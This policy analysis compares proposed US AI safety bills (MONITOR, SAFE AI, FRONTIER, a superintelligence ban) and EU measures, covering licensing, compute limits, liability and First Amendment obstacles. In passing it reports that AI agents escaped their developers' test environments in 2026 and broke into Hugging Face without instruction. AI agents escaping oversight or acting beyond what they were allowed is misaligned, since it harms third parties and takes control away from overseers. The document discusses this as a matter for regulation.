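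European leaders want to catch up in AI as well as slow frontier development. At a meeting in Dublin on 13 November they called for more investment in AI, and von der Leyen described plans for seven large AI computing centres, called "gigafactories", with about €30 billion of funding. *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that António Costa, the president of the European Council, also stressed supervision and international cooperation. The leaders will return to the subject in February 2027. A country can build computing centres and still support common safety rules, but the investment has a budget before there is any text for the rules.

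The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised in the autumn to keep seeking an agreement despite American resistance. She argued that regulation can help innovation by building trust. By November she was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The EU was also warning by then that competition was pushing companies to release powerful models without enough testing.

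Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the American midterm elections, helped by voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global rules with the new Congress, though Uuk notes that she expected this to take time. Congress can pass laws that match European ones, but it cannot negotiate a treaty without the president. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump again rejected global regulation of AI in Shenzhen, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

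## Stronger measures that neither government has adopted

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted four bills that would go further than any American law in force, but none has become law. Those already introduced will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
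| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Approval before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Binding standards, limits on growth in capability, liability | Discussion draft of 2 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Evaluations and a power to block models | Revised version of a July bill |
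| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | A ban and a pause | Introduced in September |

In the EU, only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. It has proposed only one of these measures, a directive on liability for AI, which was not adopted.

### Approval before release

Under a licensing scheme, a model stays off the market until an official says yes. A typical scheme would run as follows:

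1. A developer that wants to release a model above some threshold applies to a regulator. It submits its test results, its safeguards and its plan for protecting the model's weights.
2. Government staff or independent testers repeat the most important tests and try to defeat the safeguards.
3. By a fixed deadline, the regulator approves the model, approves it with conditions (for example, that the weights stay private) or refuses and gives reasons.
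4. A developer that disagrees can go to court.
5. After release, the developer reports incidents and applies again before any major change. The regulator can suspend the licence.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with a wider package of AI bills, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the act as a full licensing regime under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with checks by independent verification organisations. They think it would in effect formalise the pressure that the administration has put on developers since June. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls that pressure de facto licensing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argues that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the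 mistake. He wants a law because a voluntary scheme would miss the companies that decline to join.

The best objection is that the officials who decide have a personal reason to refuse or delay approval. Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, so officials must choose how much risk to accept. If a model they approved causes a disaster, everyone will know who approved it, but if a good model arrives a year late, few people will notice the benefits lost in the meantime.

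Supporters can reply that Congress could set a deadline, after which the developer could proceed with the model unless the regulator had objected. Under a 1938 American statute, a new drug could similarly go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration acted. In 1960 one of the agency's reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and in 1962 Congress required the agency's approval before any new drug could be sold.

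The default for models not examined by the deadline matters most when the regulator is short of staff. In the worked example, testing first was worth 40, releasing untested was worth −150 and never releasing was worth 0. If the regulator examines a share *h* of models by the deadline and the rest are approved automatically, the scheme is worth 40*h* − 150(1 − *h*), or 190*h* − 150, which is positive only when *h* is above 79%. If the rest have to wait, it is worth 40*h*, which is never negative. Automatic approval therefore suits a well-staffed regulator, and a new one is unlikely to be well staffed.

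The MONITOR Act's reliance on outside verifiers would ease the shortage, but the verifiers' independence could depend on who pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers paid them. Congress could avoid a similar conflict of interest by having the regulator choose the verifier for each model and set the fee.

### Limits on capability and its growth

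A licence judges one finished model at a time. Some people would also limit how capable models may become, or how fast.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI do this. Its sponsors released an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a second Targeted News Service release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills that would set up a federal testing regime. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI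 ban fully automated AI research.

Inputs such as training compute are easier to limit than capability because officials can count them. Suppose CAISI allowed a developer to double its training compute each year. A company whose largest model used 3.6 × 10^26 operations could use 7.2 × 10^26 the next year and 1.44 × 10^27 the year after. Without the limit, a company that quadrupled its compute every year would reach the same figure in one year, so the rule would give an extra year to prepare. In practice the extra time would be shorter, because researchers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computation. A limit on capability itself would avoid this problem, if anyone could measure capability well enough.

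On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

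As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* tokens, then:

Perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If a model gave the three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum that no model could go below without adequate safeguards.

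Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It takes little computation to measure, and it remains useful as models improve, whereas exams for AI models tend to become too easy. It also falls fairly predictably as developers add data and computation, so a company could estimate before a training run whether the model would cross the threshold.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model practises tasks.

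Some older evidence supports the first of these criticisms. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted the next token better than people did, years before any model could do a day's work as a programmer. The test would also be unusually easy to game, because the developer would want a bad score. It could leave text resembling the test passages out of the training data, and the model would predict those passages poorly while remaining just as good at hacking. The point about reinforcement learning follows from how companies build models. The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and makes the model much better at tasks without necessarily improving its predictions, so a company at the limit would have a strong reason to spend its money on that stage.

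OpenAI could answer that an imperfect shared measure is better than none, and that developers could combine it with direct tests for dangerous abilities. That seems right, but developers would then be relying mostly on the direct tests.

American competition law also complicates any limit that companies set between themselves. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors to restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to hold back their best products could well be one. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' society defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. Congress could exempt a safety agreement, or it could give the decision to an agency, as the SAFE AI Act does.

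### A pause or a ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop development rather than slow it. Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that Sanders and Casar announced the bill in early September, the same week news broke of another escape by OpenAI's agents. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of a list of "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

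Some developers want a pause to be possible but not yet mandatory. In June, Anthropic argued that the world needed a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill's sponsors have a good reason to include precursors to superintelligence, because a ban on superintelligence alone would apply too late to matter. But any list of precursors that starts early enough to be safe is likely to include useful products, and the sponsors have to decide how many of them to give up.

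It is harder to know whether other countries are complying, but for now the amount of hardware needed for large training runs makes them easier to detect. A chip of the kind that dominated AI training in 2024 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of 3.6 × 10^26 operations takes about 10.4 million chip-days, which is 104 days on 100,000 chips or 28 years on 1,000. A hundred thousand such chips draw roughly as much electricity as a small city, so satellites and power records would probably reveal them.

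Verification becomes harder over time. If better methods halved the computation needed each year, the same capability would take one thirty-second as much after five years, and 1,000 chips, which fit in an ordinary building, could reach it in under 11 months. A short pause is therefore much easier to verify than a permanent ban.

Outsiders who can see a data centre cannot tell what it is being used for, because computers training a forbidden model look much like computers answering customers' questions. A nuclear test, by contrast, sends a shock wave through the ground that monitors can detect. To check a data centre, inspectors would need access to the building or to records from the chips. No government has agreed to that, and the talks between Washington and Beijing have not covered it.

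Supporters of a ban can reply that governments could track most advanced chips from the factory, because a few companies make nearly all of them, and that arms control has never needed perfect verification. An agreement works if other parties can discover cheating and respond before it reaches a dangerous scale. This is a fair standard, but meeting it requires inspectors and chip registers, which do not exist. The US could impose a domestic ban without them, but the argument about less careful rivals would then apply in full.

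In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. It would not affect today's products, which addresses *Reason*'s objection, but compliance would be harder to verify. An inspector would have to read a company's research records to find out whether a person or a model designed an experiment, because counting chips would not reveal this.

### Liability for catastrophic harm

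Liability lets a developer decide how much care to take but makes it pay for the damage it causes. If the developer expects to pay for all of that damage, it has a financial reason to take the right amount of care, and no official has to define what that amount is.

The usual objection to liability is that no company can pay more than it is worth. This is why the developer in the earlier example, who could pay only 500, found it profitable to release a dangerous model. If releasing the model brings a gain of 100 and carries a 10% chance of disaster, liability deters only developers worth more than 1,000.

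Liability deters much less when disasters are rarer and larger. If the chance of a disaster is 1% and the loss is 50,000, the expected harm to society is still 500, but a developer worth 1,500, which liability deterred before, now expects to lose only 15. The worst outcomes that campaigners fear might leave no court to award damages.

One proposal is to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would want to see tests before covering a model because they would lose money if it caused harm, so liability would affect developers before release. The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957. Operators must also contribute to a shared fund after a major accident, though the law caps what they owe. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, which suggests that full cover would be hard to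 buy.

Another proposal, from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, is to award punitive damages for near misses. If a model escaped and did minor damage, a court would add punitive damages based on how much harm the escape could have caused. Developers would then pay for dangerous behaviour while they were still solvent. However, the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual harm will rarely be constitutional, and the awards Weil proposes might have to be far larger.

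The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face is the obvious example of such an action, since nobody told the agents to do it. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the developer holds the records. The rule would be less clearly useful when a criminal deliberately uses a model, because somebody would then have intended the action.

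The EU tried to make such cases easier to prove. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, under which courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

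The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, partly overlaps with this measure. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and, for the first time, expressly covers software, including AI systems. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

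The directive has limits that matter for catastrophic risk. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. If a defective model shut down a hospital, the family of a patient who died could sue, but the hospital could not recover the cost of its computers. Hugging Face could not have used the directive either. A maker also escapes liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence. The defence helps a company most when its model fails in a way nobody had foreseen, and such failures are the main reason for taking precautions.

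### A milder bill and its rivals

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan compromise with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version, H.R. 9925, scaled developers' duties to their size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), these duties included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and the bill set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

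Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Like the MONITOR and SAFE bills, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Officials could stop a model without first saying what would make one acceptable, which developers may find harder to plan for than a strict standard. Trahan's supporters can reply that any standard written in 2026 might soon be wrong, and that a regulator that can block models would be a large improvement over a voluntary review.

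Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, although Trahan says the two are still talking. His absence reflects the removal of a provision that many Republicans and most developers want from Congress, a national standard that overrides state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws in exchange for imposing a duty of care on developers and letting the government block unsafe models.

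Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Hashim attributes this to the company's business interests. A federal law could therefore reduce the government's present powers as well as add to them.

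### Which measures pass the five tests

| Measure | Timing | Burden of proof | Power to stop | Reach | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | At home only |
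| Liability alone | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

The MONITOR Act covers too little because it requires approval at release, and the agents that escaped in 2026 were running inside their developers' test environments. The SAFE AI Act is the best precaution overall because its evaluators would see models before internal use. It does not fully reverse the burden of proof, because although a developer must meet the government's standards, the commerce secretary can block a model only after deciding that it is too dangerous. OpenAI's plan asks developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards, but nobody could stop a developer that broke its commitments. Liability is a weak precaution because it applies after harm has occurred, although a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no inspector has seen.

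### What American law stands in the way

A president cannot create a licensing system by order. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear authorisation before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. Requiring permission to release a frontier model very likely raises such a question. The export order against Anthropic avoided the need for a new law by relying on a strained reading of an old statute, and its legality remains in doubt.

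An act of Congress would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require a speaker to get permission before speaking. The act's chances in court would therefore depend heavily on whether a model counts as speech.

The best precedent for developers is about encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that the government's licensing rules for exporting it were unconstitutional. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Programmers read source code to learn from each other, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, which weakens the comparison.

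Governments also have a precedent. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for copying protected DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban was directed at what the program did. A law could rely on the same reasoning if it restricted models for their ability to break into computers, but not if it restricted them for their output about politics.

A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do, and users also have a right to receive information. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Instructions for building a weapon would be a poor case for testing whether such output is protected.

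If courts did treat models as speech, they might also decide who bears the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to review films before release only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film, and carried the burden of proof there. Under a licensing scheme on those terms, the government could still stop a model's release but could not make the developer prove the model safe. This limit is most likely to apply to open-weight models, because putting a file on the internet is closer to publishing than running a service for customers is. Open-weight models are also where officials most need to act before release, because they cannot recall the weights afterwards.

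Careful drafting would reduce the danger. Congress could define the trigger by what a model can do, set short deadlines and let developers go to court quickly. Liability avoids most of the danger because it punishes harm after it occurs, without requiring anyone's permission first.

### What the November elections changed

Congress produced many AI bills before the elections but held hardly any votes on them. By mid-September, none of the 11 bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

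The administration preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier safety with Donald Trump. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, one of the steps the original FRONTIER Act would have required by law.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so they can choose committee chairs, hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's help. The law firm WilmerHale, advising companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects inquiries to begin early in the new Congress. It also warns companies to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell regulators, because investigators can compare their conduct with what they promised in writing.

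The elections did less to improve the chances of new laws. Under the Senate's usual rules, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to advance, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a binding law needs either the president's consent or the votes of many Republicans. Some seem open to persuasion. Maloy has signed on to the strictest of the three regulatory bills, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes her as saying that developers should show "they've done their homework" before wide release. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

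States can act in the meantime. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress legislates, states have a political opportunity and a moral duty to protect their citizens. All three bills that would create a federal regulator would let stronger state laws stand. In 2025, by contrast, the House voted to suspend such laws for ten years.

The delay before the SAFE AI Act took effect may be a bigger obstacle than winning the votes to pass it. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and Trump signed it that month, evaluators would arrive at the companies in about July 2028. The most advanced models could change considerably in that time. In July 2025, 17 months before December 2026, the drafters of the EU's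 Code of Practice still named OpenAI's o3 as one of the most advanced models in the world.
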